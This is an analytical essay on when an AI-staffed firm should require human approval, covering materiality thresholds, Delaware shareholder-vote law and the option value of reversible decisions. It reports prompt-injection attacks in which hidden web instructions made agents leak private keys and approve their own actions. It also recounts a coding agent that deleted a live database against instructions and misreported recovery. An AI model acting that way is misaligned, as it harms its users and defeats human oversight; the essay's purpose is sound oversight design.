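SEC staff wrote their 1999 bulletin partly because companies were using percentage thresholds as an allowance for deliberate errors. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* recounts a speech from the previous autumn in which the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, said that companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then excuse them as too small to matter. The SEC described this as an increasing practice when it announced the bulletin. Neither statement includes a count of companies, so they show that the practice existed and worried the regulator, but not how common it was.

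Evidence on the thresholds is also thin. The 1999 bulletin mentions two older studies, one finding little uniformity among auditors and the other suggesting that many used 5% to 10% of net income. Researchers have seldom seen the actual figures. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, a study based on documents that the eight largest American audit firms gave PCAOB inspectors, notes that most earlier work had to infer auditors' thresholds from the errors that companies later corrected. Those corrections reflect the judgement of managers as well as auditors.

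Ciferi, a vendor's blog for auditors, reports that an FRC review found some firms using the highest working figure their internal guidance allowed in all or most of their audits, without explaining why. This account is second-hand, so it deserves some caution, but the habit is understandable because a higher figure generally means less work. A manager at the distributor who could choose any threshold between $5,000 and $50,000 might well choose $50,000 for the same reason. The FRC requires auditors to write down the figure and the factors behind it, and the distributor's owners could ask the same of whoever sets the threshold.

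### From the accounts to a single payment

At $500,000, the distributor's approval threshold would be about 130 times its average payment. Twenty fraudulent payments just below the threshold would use up a year's profit without any officer seeing them. The figure is reasonable for auditors because they use it to judge a year's accounts as a whole, usually after the transactions have happened. The company may never recover a payment to a fraudster, even if it corrects its accounts.

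Materiality also concerns whether the accounts are accurate, not whether a decision was wise. If an agent spends $2 million on inventory nobody wants and records the loss correctly, the accounts contain no error. And because the test protects investors, a mistake that ruins one customer can be immaterial if it is tiny for the firm.

The owners can still use the accountants' $500,000 as a yearly limit on losses from all missed bad payments. In the earlier example, a $10,000 threshold missed up to three bad payments of $10,000 and one of $2,000 every month. Those losses come to at most $384,000 a year, which leaves $116,000 for bad payments that officers approve by mistake. If the owners raise the threshold to $20,000, and two of the six larger bad payments each month are between $10,000 and $20,000, the possible loss from missed payments rises to $864,000 a year, well over the limit.

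Expected loss offers a separate check, because it shows when a review is worth its cost. A review pays for itself when

p × L × d > c

where p is the probability that the payment is bad, L is the amount the firm would lose, d is the chance that the officer notices, and c is the cost of the review. Ten minutes at $150 an hour costs $25. If officers noticed every bad payment, the earlier figures would give these results:

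| Size of payment | Payments a month | Bad payments a month | Smallest payment worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10,000 | 400 | 6 | about $1,700 |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | 1,400 | 3 | about $11,700 |
| Below $2,000 | 2,200 | 1 | $55,000 |

Every payment above $10,000 is worth reviewing, but no payment in the lower two groups is large enough to justify the cost of a review. Reviewing the top group would pay for itself as long as officers caught at least one in six bad payments.

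So $10,000 passes both checks, but the fraud figures are invented. A real firm would have to use its own records, and ten bad payments a month is a small sample, so the threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of two in the first year. The FRC expects auditors to revise materiality if they learn something during the audit that would have led them to set a different figure. The distributor should likewise recalculate its threshold when the fraud rate changes.

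Neither check works for a decision without an amount. An agent that gives another agent authority to sign contracts spends nothing, and the expected loss depends on every contract the second agent might later sign. The owners would have to name such decisions in the rule.

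## Reserving changes to the organisation itself: shareholder votes on fundamental transactions

Company law already bars managers from taking some decisions alone. Directors normally run a company, and its shareholders have little say between elections. But a merger, a sale of the whole business or a dissolution (the company's legal end) changes what the shareholders own, so the law often gives them a vote first. This suggests a second test for human approval, which is whether the decision changes what the organisation is or who controls it.

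A size threshold can miss such decisions. If the invented distributor merged with a rival by swapping shares, it might pay the rival no money, so the $10,000 threshold would not apply.

### "Substantially all" in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 271 of the state's *General Corporation Law*, a board may sell, lease or exchange "all or substantially all" of a company's assets only if shareholders approve at a meeting called with at least 20 days' notice. Approval requires a majority of all voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Directors can still call off the sale after shareholders approve it.

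Judges once required every shareholder to agree to a sale of all a company's assets, as the Delaware Court of Chancery recounts in *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc* (2004). Legislators replaced unanimity with a majority, and in 1967 they added "substantially all" so that a company couldn't avoid the vote by keeping some minor property. They never defined the phrase. Its meaning still comes from court cases, according to a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022, updated June 2026).

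The leading test comes from Quillen (1974), a judge of the same court, in *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc*. Under this test, a sale needs a shareholder vote if the assets are "quantitatively vital" to the company's operation and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. Signal had started in oil in 1922, later bought a truck maker and an aerospace firm, and wanted to sell its oil business for more than $480 million. The sale did not meet the test, because oil brought in only about 15% of revenue and buying and selling whole businesses had become ordinary for Signal.

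In *Katz v. Bregman*, Marvel (1981) applied the same test and ordered a vote. Plant Industries had sold several unprofitable American subsidiaries and planned to sell its Canadian one, which made steel drums. It intended to switch to making plastic drums, which Marvel called a "radical departure" from its successful line of business.

In *Hollinger*, a newspaper group wanted to sell Britain's Telegraph newspapers for $1.2 billion. Its controlling shareholder demanded a vote and argued, among other things, that the Telegraph's owner could dine with the Queen. The judge refused the vote. He considered only economic importance and read "substantially all" of the company as "essentially everything". The Telegraph did not meet that test, because the group's Chicago newspapers were about as important.

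Mandiant sold its FireEye product business without a shareholder vote. In *Altieri v. Alexy* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a challenge to the sale, partly because Mandiant was a cybersecurity company both before and after it.

| Business sold | Share of assets | Share of revenue | Share of earnings | Vote needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal's oil business (*Gimbel*) | 26% | about 15% | about 15% | No |
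| Plant's Canadian business (*Katz*) | 51% | 44.9% | 52.4% | Yes |
| Telegraph newspapers (*Hollinger*) | 35.7% | 49.0% | 57.4% | No |
| FireEye (*Altieri*) | about 38% | 57% | not given | No |

No cutoff based on revenue or earnings fits these results, because the Telegraph contributed a larger share of both than Plant's Canadian business did, yet only Plant's shareholders got their vote. A cutoff at 45% of assets would match all four results, but only using the values in the companies' accounts. At the prices bidders offered, the Telegraph made up 56% to 57% of the combined value of the group's two main businesses. Quillen also discussed an older dispute in which a company said it had sold 47.4% of its assets, but the court looked at what the assets were actually worth and put the share at 75% or more.

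The businesses each company would keep explain the results better. Plant's Canadian business made $5.3 million in profit in 1980, while its American businesses lost $4.5 million. Without the Canadian business, the shareholders would have owned a loss-making company that planned to enter a new trade. The newspaper group and Mandiant both kept substantial businesses in the trades they were already in.

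This is a narrow trigger. If the distributor had two profitable divisions of equal size, its agents could probably sell either one without a vote. Delaware can tolerate a narrow trigger partly because directors owe duties to shareholders and courts enforce them. Signal's directors approved the $480 million sale in a couple of hours, at a meeting called on a day and a half's notice. Quillen found no right to a vote, but he was willing to halt the sale because the price might have been far too low. His condition was that the plaintiff put up $25 million in security (*Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc*, Delaware Supreme Court, 1974). An AI agent owes no such duties, so the distributor needs a broader trigger than Delaware's.

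### Amendments after Hollinger

The newspaper group also argued that it needed no vote because it was not selling its own assets. The Telegraph belonged to a British subsidiary six levels down in the corporate structure. The judge did not have to decide the point, but he warned that accepting it would make the vote easy to avoid, since most public companies hold their businesses through subsidiaries. Clagg (2009), in *An "Easily Side-Stepped" and "Largely Hortatory" Gesture*, examines the amendment that followed in 2005, under which section 271 counts the assets of wholly owned subsidiaries as the parent's own. That wording does not seem to cover a subsidiary in which an outsider holds even one share.

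Another dispute was over whether the board of an insolvent company needs a shareholder vote to transfer pledged assets for the benefit of secured creditors. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in a case about Stream TV that it does, as the law firm Stradley Ronon explains in its note *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law*. In 2023 legislators added an exception that lets a board dispose of pledged assets without a vote, in place of a seizure by the lender, if the sale reduces the debt by at least what the assets are worth.

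The exception is sensible for a company that would lose the assets anyway. But under the Delaware Code, a board can also pledge assets without a vote unless the company's charter requires one. An agent at the distributor could therefore borrow against every warehouse, miss the repayments and lose the business to the lender without any shareholder vote. An approval rule that covers sales should cover pledges too.

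### Fixed percentages

Other lawmakers have tried numerical tests. The Model Business Corporation Act is a template that American states can adopt as their company law. According to the American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020), 33 jurisdictions have adopted all or substantially all of it. Its test for a sale of assets depends on what the company would have left. In Maine's version, shareholders must approve a sale that would leave the company without "a significant continuing business activity" (Maine Legislature, *Shareholder approval of certain dispositions*).

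The Act adds a safe harbour, under which a company needs no vote if it keeps a business that represented at least 25% of its total assets and at least 25% of either its revenue or its pre-tax income in the last financial year. Wyoming's version, reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes this conclusive, so a shareholder can't argue that the remaining business is insignificant. A company that misses these thresholds doesn't automatically need a vote, but it has to rely on the Act's general wording.

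The distributor could use the safe harbour to sell about three-quarters of itself if it kept a business with $30 million of assets and $50 million of revenue. Plant Industries would apparently have qualified too, since it was keeping 49% of its remaining assets and 55% of its revenue. The safe harbour gives lawyers certainty, but it would have removed the only vote that shareholders won in the four Delaware cases.

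In Britain, by contrast, companies with a premium listing in London needed shareholders' approval until 29 July 2024 for any deal that reached 25% of the company's size on one of several measures. All four Delaware sales would have passed that threshold on assets alone. The FCA, which also makes the listing rules, then replaced the vote with a duty to disclose details of the deal, as Freshfields' *Reform of the UK listing regime rules finalised* explains.

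The new UK listing rules were meant to attract more companies to London, according to HSF Kramer's *New UK Listing Rules 2024* (2024). The regulator wanted to "remove frictions to growth", as quoted in Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA announce new UK Listing Rules coming into force*, and to rely on investors to make their own decisions from the information disclosed. A shareholder vote takes weeks and may fail, so a seller might well prefer a slightly lower bid from a buyer that doesn't need a vote.

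The main objection is that disclosure gives shareholders no way to stop the deal. They can sell their shares, but the price may already have fallen. Mandiant's shares dropped by 17.6% when it announced the FireEye sale. Shareholders can also vote against the directors later, but that doesn't reverse the deal. Norton Rose Fulbright's *UK listing reforms radical reset to take effect on 29 July 2024* reports that the regulator will formally review the new regime after five years.

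The regulator kept shareholder votes for the most drastic changes. Shareholders must still approve a reverse takeover, which is a deal at least as large as the company or one that fundamentally changes its business (A&O Shearman, *FCA publishes final UK Listing Rules for commercial companies*). They must also approve a company's departure from the exchange (IR Society, *FCA overhauls listing rules to boost growth and innovation*).

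The case for repeal is weaker for an AI-staffed organisation. A public company may have to consult thousands of shareholders, but the distributor could ask its owners or one of its officers within a day. Its owners may also have no market for their shares.

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also protect control by generally requiring a shareholder vote before a listed company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of those it already has, with exceptions such as public offerings. Suppose the distributor has 10 million shares and issues 2 million to one investor. The company receives money and loses no assets, but the investor now has a sixth of the votes, and an owner who held 51% now holds 42.5%.

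### Sales carried out in steps

A company can also sell off its assets gradually. Liberty Media's bond contract restricted it from disposing of substantially all its assets, including through a "series of transactions". In a dispute between Liberty and the bondholders' trustee, both sides agreed that the latest of four transactions was too small to breach this restriction on its own, and the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that it could not add the four together.

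The judge relied on the step-transaction doctrine, under which separate steps count as one deal if the parties planned them as parts of a single result, if no step made sense without the others, or if the first step committed the parties to the rest. The trustee objected that the contract already covered a series of transactions and did not mention the doctrine, but the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling.

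The doctrine is suited to catching people who disguise a plan, but AI agents could break up a firm without having one. Suppose that each year an agent at the distributor sells the least profitable fifth of the firm's assets, deciding independently of earlier years. After five years, the $120 million of assets would be down to about $39 million. No single sale would come near half of the firm, and a court might find nothing connecting them. The Model Act's safe harbour has a similar gap because it measures what a company keeps only against the last financial year. A company that kept 30% of its business one year, and 30% of the remainder the next, would end up with 9%.

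Earlier sales can even make a later vote less likely. Quillen treated Signal's sale of over $200 million of refining and marketing assets in five years as a sign that restructuring was normal for the company. In *Hollinger*, the Delaware Court of Chancery observed that the group had already halved its assets by selling Canadian newspapers without a vote. This reasoning is fair to investors who knew the company's habits when they bought shares. But if an approval rule followed it, agents could create their own exemption by repeating an action that nobody had approved. The distributor should add up all sales since its owners last approved one and compare the total with the firm's size at that date.

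Companies can also structure a transaction in a legal form that has lighter requirements. Southerland (1963), in *Hariton v. Arco Electronics, Inc*, declined to treat a sale of assets as a "de facto merger", a transaction that has the effect of a merger but not its legal form. Pennsylvania's courts had recognised the de facto merger doctrine in 1958. The distributor's rule should follow Pennsylvania and cover any arrangement that has the same effect as a listed decision.

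### A list for an AI-staffed organisation

With those gaps closed, the distributor could require human approval for:

1. merging with another organisation, or any arrangement with the same effect;
2. dissolving the firm or filing for bankruptcy;
3. selling, leasing or pledging 25% or more of its assets, or businesses that bring in 25% or more of its revenue, counting everything since the owners last approved such a deal;
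4. changing its constitution, which includes its charter and bylaws, the written goals that its agents follow, and the rules on who can vote or appoint officers;
5. changing the approval rule itself;
6. giving agents wider powers, or running more copies of them, than a person has approved.

The 25% threshold is a choice, and of the precedents here, only the old British rule sets it that low. A government agency or a military unit has no shareholders, so the equivalent decisions would go to whoever gave it its mandate, such as a minister or a legislature.

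Some entries are easy to enforce. In Delaware, a company that dissolves by vote ceases to exist only when its certificate of dissolution, filed with the state, takes effect. The distributor could give the filing credentials to two officers and no agents. Sales and pledges are harder to catch because they begin with a contract, so catching them depends on the harness holding every signature for approval.

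### Why rules and powers belong on the list

Changing the approval rule takes a few seconds and requires no spending, but every other entry depends on it. An agent that can raise the payment threshold to $10 million can make any ordinary payment without approval. In the earlier example, even raising the threshold from $10,000 to $20,000 increased the possible yearly loss from missed payments by $480,000.

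This entry has to protect the harness's code and records as well as the written rule. An agent could leave the threshold at $10,000 but add an exemption for "trusted suppliers", replace a strict approver with a lenient one, or change the harness so that it stops checking one type of payment. It might do any of these for an innocent reason, such as clearing a backlog.

Granting a power is also free, and it authorises many later actions. Suppose an officer lets an agent use the payment tool, and the agent makes 50 payments a day at the distributor's average of $3,800. That one permission covers $190,000 a day, or $47.5 million a year. Most of those payments would fall below $10,000, so no person would see them individually. The power to create other agents or hand out permissions deserves the most caution, because an agent that has it can pass on powers that no officer considered.

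Adding copies of an agent changes the organisation even if each copy's permissions stay the same. Similarly, issuing new shares leaves existing shares intact but reduces the fraction of the company each one represents. If the distributor ran ten times as many agents and its payments grew in proportion, it would make 200 payments of more than $10,000 each day, and those alone would be more than its officers can review. Ten copies with a daily limit of $50,000 each could also spend $500,000 a day between them.

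### The objection from routine changes

Organisations change permissions constantly. An agent might need a customer's folder for an hour, a new mailbox, or access to a supplier's website. The distributor might start 50 extra copies of an agent on a busy Monday and stop them that evening. If agents needed 300 such changes a day, reviewing them would take 50 hours, but the officers have only 32. A dangerous grant could then pass unread among the harmless ones.

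Company law deals with a similar problem through authorised shares. A company's charter sets the maximum number of shares, and the directors can usually issue shares up to that maximum without amending the charter. The distributor's officers could likewise approve a set of roles, each with named tools, spending limits and a maximum number of copies. The harness would then make any change within those limits automatically. Removing a power would never need approval, but an officer would have to approve a new role, a higher maximum or an additional tool, which might happen a few times a week.

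For this to work, the harness has to check an agent's combined permissions against its role, because two harmless permissions can be dangerous together. An agent that can both read customer records and email strangers could leak the records, even though either permission may be acceptable alone. The number of copies should be capped across the whole firm as well as for each role, or agents could expand by filling every role at once.

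Replacing the language model behind an agent is a harder case because the agent's permissions stay the same, but a more capable model may find uses for its tools that the officers had not considered when they approved the role. The distributor should probably treat a new model as an expansion of the agent's powers and approve it separately for each role that can pay, sign or delete. This would add some reviews whenever a developer released an update, and the officers would need test results to judge the new model, since the list of permissions would not have changed.

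An officer who approves the wrong role can withdraw it in seconds, which is a good reason to spend less time on a new role than on a merger. But withdrawing the role won't recover money the agent has already paid out or files it has deleted.

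## Testing whether a decision can be undone

An irreversible decision is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only at a cost or delay that defeats the purpose. Such decisions are obvious candidates for human approval, and IMDA already includes them in its examples of checkpoints. The distributor's owners could easily add "irreversible" to their rule, but the harness would then have to detect irreversible actions, and the same action can be trivial or ruinous depending on the circumstances. The damage from deleting the order database, for example, depends on whether last night's backup works.

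### Four questions about reversal

The owners can test whether a decision can be undone by asking what reversing it would cost, how long that would take, who could do it and what effects would remain. The table gives invented but plausible answers for five actions.

| Action | Cost of reversal | Time needed | Who can do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a price on the website | Under $100 | Minutes | Any officer | Orders already placed at the wrong price |
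| Deleting the order database | $2,000 in staff time | Six hours | The firm's technicians | A gap since last night's backup |
| Signing a five-year lease | $300,000 | Months | The landlord, if willing | Very little |
| Paying $9,000 to a fraudster | $500 in fees | Days, or never | The bank, if the money is still there | Often the whole loss |
| Emailing the customer list to a stranger | No sum would do it | Never | Nobody | A copy outside the firm |

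A repair can cost little and still take too long. The distributor, which sells about $800,000 of goods per working day, couldn't see who had ordered what for six hours. If a firm needs an outsider to reverse an action, any estimate of the cost is partly a guess about what that person will do. The landlord, for example, might accept three months' rent or insist on all five years' rent.

The last column is the easiest to forget. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) explains that some losses are irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state, or because the available remedies are not enough. If an agent wrongly cancels a supplier's contract and reinstates it the next day, the paperwork is restored, but the supplier may start looking for other customers.

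Requiring approval for every irreversible action would be too broad. The distributor can't recover a $12 courier fee either, and nobody would want an officer to review it. A workable rule might be that an action needs approval if it could do more than $10,000 of damage that the firm cannot repair by itself within one working day. The owners, not the agent, should answer the four questions for each tool in advance, and they should treat anything they haven't assessed as irreversible.

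Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, popularised a simpler test in his letter to shareholders for 2015. He compared irreversible decisions to one-way doors, which deserve slow deliberation, and reversible ones to two-way doors, which individuals or small groups should make quickly. He worried that large companies use the slow process for both. That is a useful warning about needless referrals, but the lease and database decisions in the table can be reversed only with some expense or effort, and the owners need to know how much.

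### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping a decision open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness before anyone knew how much it would be worth intact. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan to route a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

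Suppose an action earns the distributor 10 (in thousands of dollars, say) if it acts now. Later the action will prove to be worth either another 40 or a loss of 60, with equal chance. If the firm can't undo the action, acting now is worth

10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 60 = 0

If the firm waits until it knows the outcome, it gives up the 10 but acts only in the good case, so waiting is worth

½ × 40 = 20

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the difference between what waiting is worth to someone who will learn the outcome and to someone who won't. Without learning anything, the firm would see only that the later outcomes average −10. It would never act, and waiting would be worth 0. With X for the later outcome and E for the average over what might happen,

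option value = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0) = 20 − 0 = 20

This can't be negative, because knowing the outcome before choosing never makes the average result worse.

Now suppose the firm can cancel the action after it goes wrong, paying 15 instead of losing 60. Acting now is then worth 10 + 20 − 7.5 = 22.5, which is more than the 20 from waiting. More generally, if reversal costs r, acting now is worth 30 − r/2, so the firm should act at once if r is less than 20 and wait if it is more. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* also models it as a single parameter.

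The possible gain of 40 does not affect the point at which waiting becomes better than acting now, because the firm can collect it either way. That point depends only on the 10 lost by waiting and the half chance of having to pay for reversal. So the size of an opportunity is not a good reason for an agent to skip review, unless the opportunity would disappear in the meantime. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) reaches the matching rule for investors, who should commit only when waiting would lose them more than the information they expect to gain is worth.

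### What this implies for a pause for review

Waiting is valuable in these models only because the firm learns something. The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. A pause for human review meets the last condition only if the reviewer can learn something new during it.

The earlier test for whether a review is worth its cost needs two changes to take account of this. A pause for review pays for itself when

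p × L × d > c + w

where w is the cost of waiting and L is now the loss that remains after the cheapest repair, including the cost of the repair. As before, p is the chance that the action is bad, d the chance that the officer notices and c the cost of the review. In the example, p is ½ and w is 10. If the officer notices every bad action and the review itself is free, the pause is worthwhile when L exceeds 20, as before. If the firm can't undo the action, L is 60, and the officer has to notice more than a third of the bad cases. An officer who approves everything unread has a d of zero, so the pause costs 10 and achieves nothing.

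The earlier figures for the distributor's larger payments implied that any payment above about $1,700 was worth reviewing. If the firm could somehow recover 90% of every bad payment, that cutoff would rise to about $16,700, even before counting delays. The owners could then raise their $10,000 threshold.

Some decisions depend on information that no reviewer can get, such as whether customers will like a new range of heaters. A trial order of 50 would reveal more than a committee could, so for these decisions it may be better to let the agent act on a small scale than to make it wait for approval.

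### Objections to the test

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because no one can go back in time. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Read literally, a rule about irreversible decisions would cover all 40,000 of the distributor's daily actions. Asking how much damage remains avoids most of this problem. An agent can't recover a minute spent on the wrong spreadsheet, but that minute was worth only a few cents.

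Sunstein thinks people who stress irreversibility usually mean one of two things. Sometimes they mean option value, which is a reason to pay for flexibility. Other times they mean that the loss is different in kind from anything money could buy, as with the extinction of a species. He doesn't claim that what is lost has infinite value, and he notes that this second meaning implies no particular policy. But it does show where a dollar figure misleads. The distributor could compensate a customer burned by a faulty heater, but the injury would be just as permanent, and a military unit can't reverse a death. Owners should name such losses in the rule and require approval for them whatever the estimated cost.

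A harder objection is that delay can be irreversible too. If a government postpones drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, Sunstein observes, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Sunstein (2003) argued more broadly that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. Every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a ban on risky steps forbids everything.

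This is a good objection to a rule that assumes waiting loses nothing, but it is much weaker against one that counts w. If waiting shrinks the later gain in the example from 40 to 25, waiting is worth only 12.5, and the firm should act now unless reversal costs more than 35. If a supplier's offer expires at five o'clock, waiting is worth nothing, and acting now is better at any reversal cost below 60. The agent's request to the officer should include the deadline and the document that sets it, because deadlines are easy to invent.

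Sometimes the cautious choice is to act. Sunstein describes the view that countries should cut emissions before they know how bad climate change will be, because early cuts preserve flexibility. The same reasoning supports the earlier exception for contaminated food, which the owners could extend to freezing a suspicious account or taking an extra backup. These steps can cost money, but the firm can reverse them the next day.

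### Hard cases

Whether a leak can be undone depends on what the file contains. If it holds a password, the firm can change the password in a few minutes, and the leak is mostly harmless unless someone has already used it. If it holds 5,000 home addresses, the firm has no similar fix. The harness should hold files with personal data before they leave the firm, and have the agents change any leaked password immediately.

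Nobody can reliably unsend an email. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo an acceptance that has already bound the firm or an accusation of fraud that the supplier has forwarded to a lawyer. Labelling the email tool as reversible or irreversible can't distinguish these cases, so a model would have to read the text of each email.

Only a test restoration shows whether a deleted database can be recovered from a backup. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive responded by promising to separate test databases from live ones. An agent could just as easily make the opposite mistake about recovery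 and report that a backup exists when it doesn't. A backup also gives little protection if the agent can delete it.

Ars Technica reported that case alongside another from the same month, in which an apparently reversible command destroyed a user's files. Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, failed, and didn't notice. It then tried to move the files into the missing folder one at a time, but each move instead renamed the file and overwrote the previous one. Moving a file is easy to reverse when it works, so a developer might reasonably have marked the command as safe.

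An organisation can also lock itself in through a series of steps, each of which it could undo at the time. Say an agent at the distributor moves 2% of the firm's purchases each month to the cheapest supplier. The firm could undo any one month's change for $5,000. After 40 months, 80% of its purchases depend on a single company, and the former suppliers have closed warehouses or sold their capacity to others. Returning to the old arrangement might take a year and cost millions. Applying the four questions to each step separately will never reveal this. Someone has to apply them every few months to the combined result of these steps, and ask what it would take to get back to the arrangement a person last approved.

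### How agent systems apply the test

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype in which agents browse the web, run code and handle files while a person supervises. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button may be, and scrolling a page never is. The system asks the user before taking any action labelled "always" and takes those labelled "never" immediately.

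A language model judges the uncertain cases. Its instructions require approval if the answer to any of four questions is yes:

- Could the action have real-world consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause irreversible changes or take complex steps to undo?
- Does it affect data integrity, privacy or significant system state?
- Could it affect other users or outsiders "in any impactful way"?

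If the judge is unsure, it should require approval. The instructions also give examples, such as submitting a form or making a purchase. Only one of the questions is about reversal, and the word "impactful" leaves the judge about as much discretion as "major consequence" would. Magentic-UI therefore uses fixed lists for actions that always or never need approval, and a general standard for those in between.

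Mozannar and colleagues attacked the prototype in 24 scenarios, using methods such as fake browser updates and web pages containing hidden instructions. No attack succeeded under the default settings, but approval was only one layer of the defence. When a user told an agent to read a private login key, the agent asked permission, but it failed even with permission because the key was outside the sealed environment where it worked. After the researchers switched the protections off, hidden instructions got the system to send out private keys, and to log into its own interface and approve its own actions, which shows why an approval button has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

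Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the prototype for an hour each. Six thought approval for adding an item to a shopping cart was unnecessary, which makes sense because one click removes it. Several wanted approval for payments, and one mentioned sending emails. None of this measures how often the judge lets an irreversible click through in ordinary use, which is the figure the distributor would most want.

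Labels can also be too broad. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for agents that manage a supermarket chain's supplies. One rule forbids irreversible actions without human confirmation and names purchase orders as an example, while another requires approval for orders above $10,000. In one scenario, an agent found that both rules applied to a $45,000 order and referred it to a manager. But if every purchase order is irreversible, the $10,000 threshold has no effect. Even a $40 order for printer paper would need confirmation, although most suppliers would cancel it after a phone call. Another of their rules requires human approval of orders only "where applicable", so they may not have meant every order to need confirmation.

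### A budget for irreversible actions

Instead of judging each action separately, an organisation could limit how much irreversible change an agent causes in total. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes such an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each tool call receives a score from 0 to 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The classification takes into account whether anyone can reverse the change, how many people or things it affects and how urgently someone would have to reverse it. The system adds up the scores:

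I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

where ι(a) is the score of action a. When the total reaches a budget that the commander has set, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. The agent also has to show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use, so that the commander can step in early.

Groups of agents also have a joint budget. In Sahoo's worked scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5.0, and the group has a joint budget of 25.0. If all the drones used their budgets at the same rate, the group would have to pause when each had used just over 3. Tracking totals has an advantage over checking actions one at a time, because many small commitments can add up before any of them looks serious.

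The scenario is invented, though, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real agents. A small error in the scores could determine whether the agents pause at all. If the distributor's 40,000 daily actions averaged 0.001 each, they would use up a firm-wide budget of 25 after 25,000 actions. If they averaged half that, the agents would finish the day with 5 left and never pause.

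The formula has other problems. A drone with a budget of 5.0 could take five completely irreversible actions before it had to stop, so any action with a high score also needs its own approval. Because no score can exceed 1, permanently deleting one customer's record could score nearly the same as deleting all of them. The budget also wouldn't limit the distributor's drift towards a single supplier, because each monthly change scores 0 if it is fully reversible, and the total is still 0 after forty changes.

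When the budget runs out, the officer has to decide whether to grant another 25 points, after thousands of actions they haven't seen. They could easily start treating this as routine. A list of the ten actions that used the most points would at least give them something to examine.

### Making an action reversible instead

Even if only 1% of the distributor's daily actions were irreversible, its officers couldn't review them all. The owners can reduce that number by making more actions reversible. In the earlier example, the right to cancel for a fee of 15 raised the value of the firm's best choice from 20 to 22.5, so the firm should pay up to 2.5 for that right, and up to 10 for the right to cancel for free.

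Soft deletion is probably the cheapest method. When an agent deletes a file, the system hides it for 30 days before erasing it. If the distributor's agents deleted 200 files a day, reviewing them all would take 33 hours, more than the officers' whole day, while storing them for another month might cost a few dollars. The agents must not be able to erase the hidden files early or shorten the 30 days. Some files will still have to be erased quickly and permanently, for instance when a customer has a legal right to it, and the owners should give that task to a separate tool with its own approval.

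A holding period does something similar for payments and emails. The harness could hold every payment to a new bank account for 24 hours and meanwhile ask the supplier to confirm the account through the contact details already on file. If a fraudster had altered the account number, the real supplier would probably object. If the supplier doesn't reply, an officer should decide whether to send the payment. For emails, ten minutes in the outbox might be enough for a separate model to spot a wrong attachment.

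With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. If an agent orders $60,000 of stock from a new supplier and there is a 4% chance that the supplier is fake, the expected loss is $2,400. A $25 review by an officer who spots half of all fake suppliers would reduce that loss by $1,200, for a net saving of $1,175. Escrow at a 1% fee would cost $600 but could prevent the whole loss, for a net saving of $1,800. Someone still has to inspect the delivery before releasing the money, because a fake supplier could send worthless goods.

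## Counting effects on people outside the organisation

The tests so far mostly measure how a decision affects the organisation that makes it. Suppose an agent at the invented distributor dismisses a warehouse worker who earns $40,000 a year. Hiring a replacement might cost the firm $3,000, which is immaterial to its investors, and the $10,000 threshold doesn't apply because the agent makes no payment. But the worker loses their whole income. Similarly, a landlord with 5,000 flats loses almost nothing by refusing one tenant, who may have nowhere else to live.

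The earlier formula for whether a review is worth its cost can include these losses. Say 5% of the agent's dismissals are mistakes, and each costs the worker $20,000 in lost wages. A two-hour review costs $300 and catches half the mistakes. If L includes only the firm's $3,000 loss per mistake, the review saves 0.05 × 3,000 × 0.5 = $75 on average and isn't worth doing. If L also includes the worker's $20,000, the review saves $575 on average and is worth doing.

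Someone still has to find these decisions among the 40,000 daily actions. Lawmakers have tried to define them by how seriously they affect a person and by listing areas of life such as credit, work and housing.

### Testing for the effect on a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Ending someone's state benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan does not change the applicant's legal rights, but the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of what Article 22 covers.

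An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention, according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In those cases, human involvement may come only after the decision, and only if someone asks for it.

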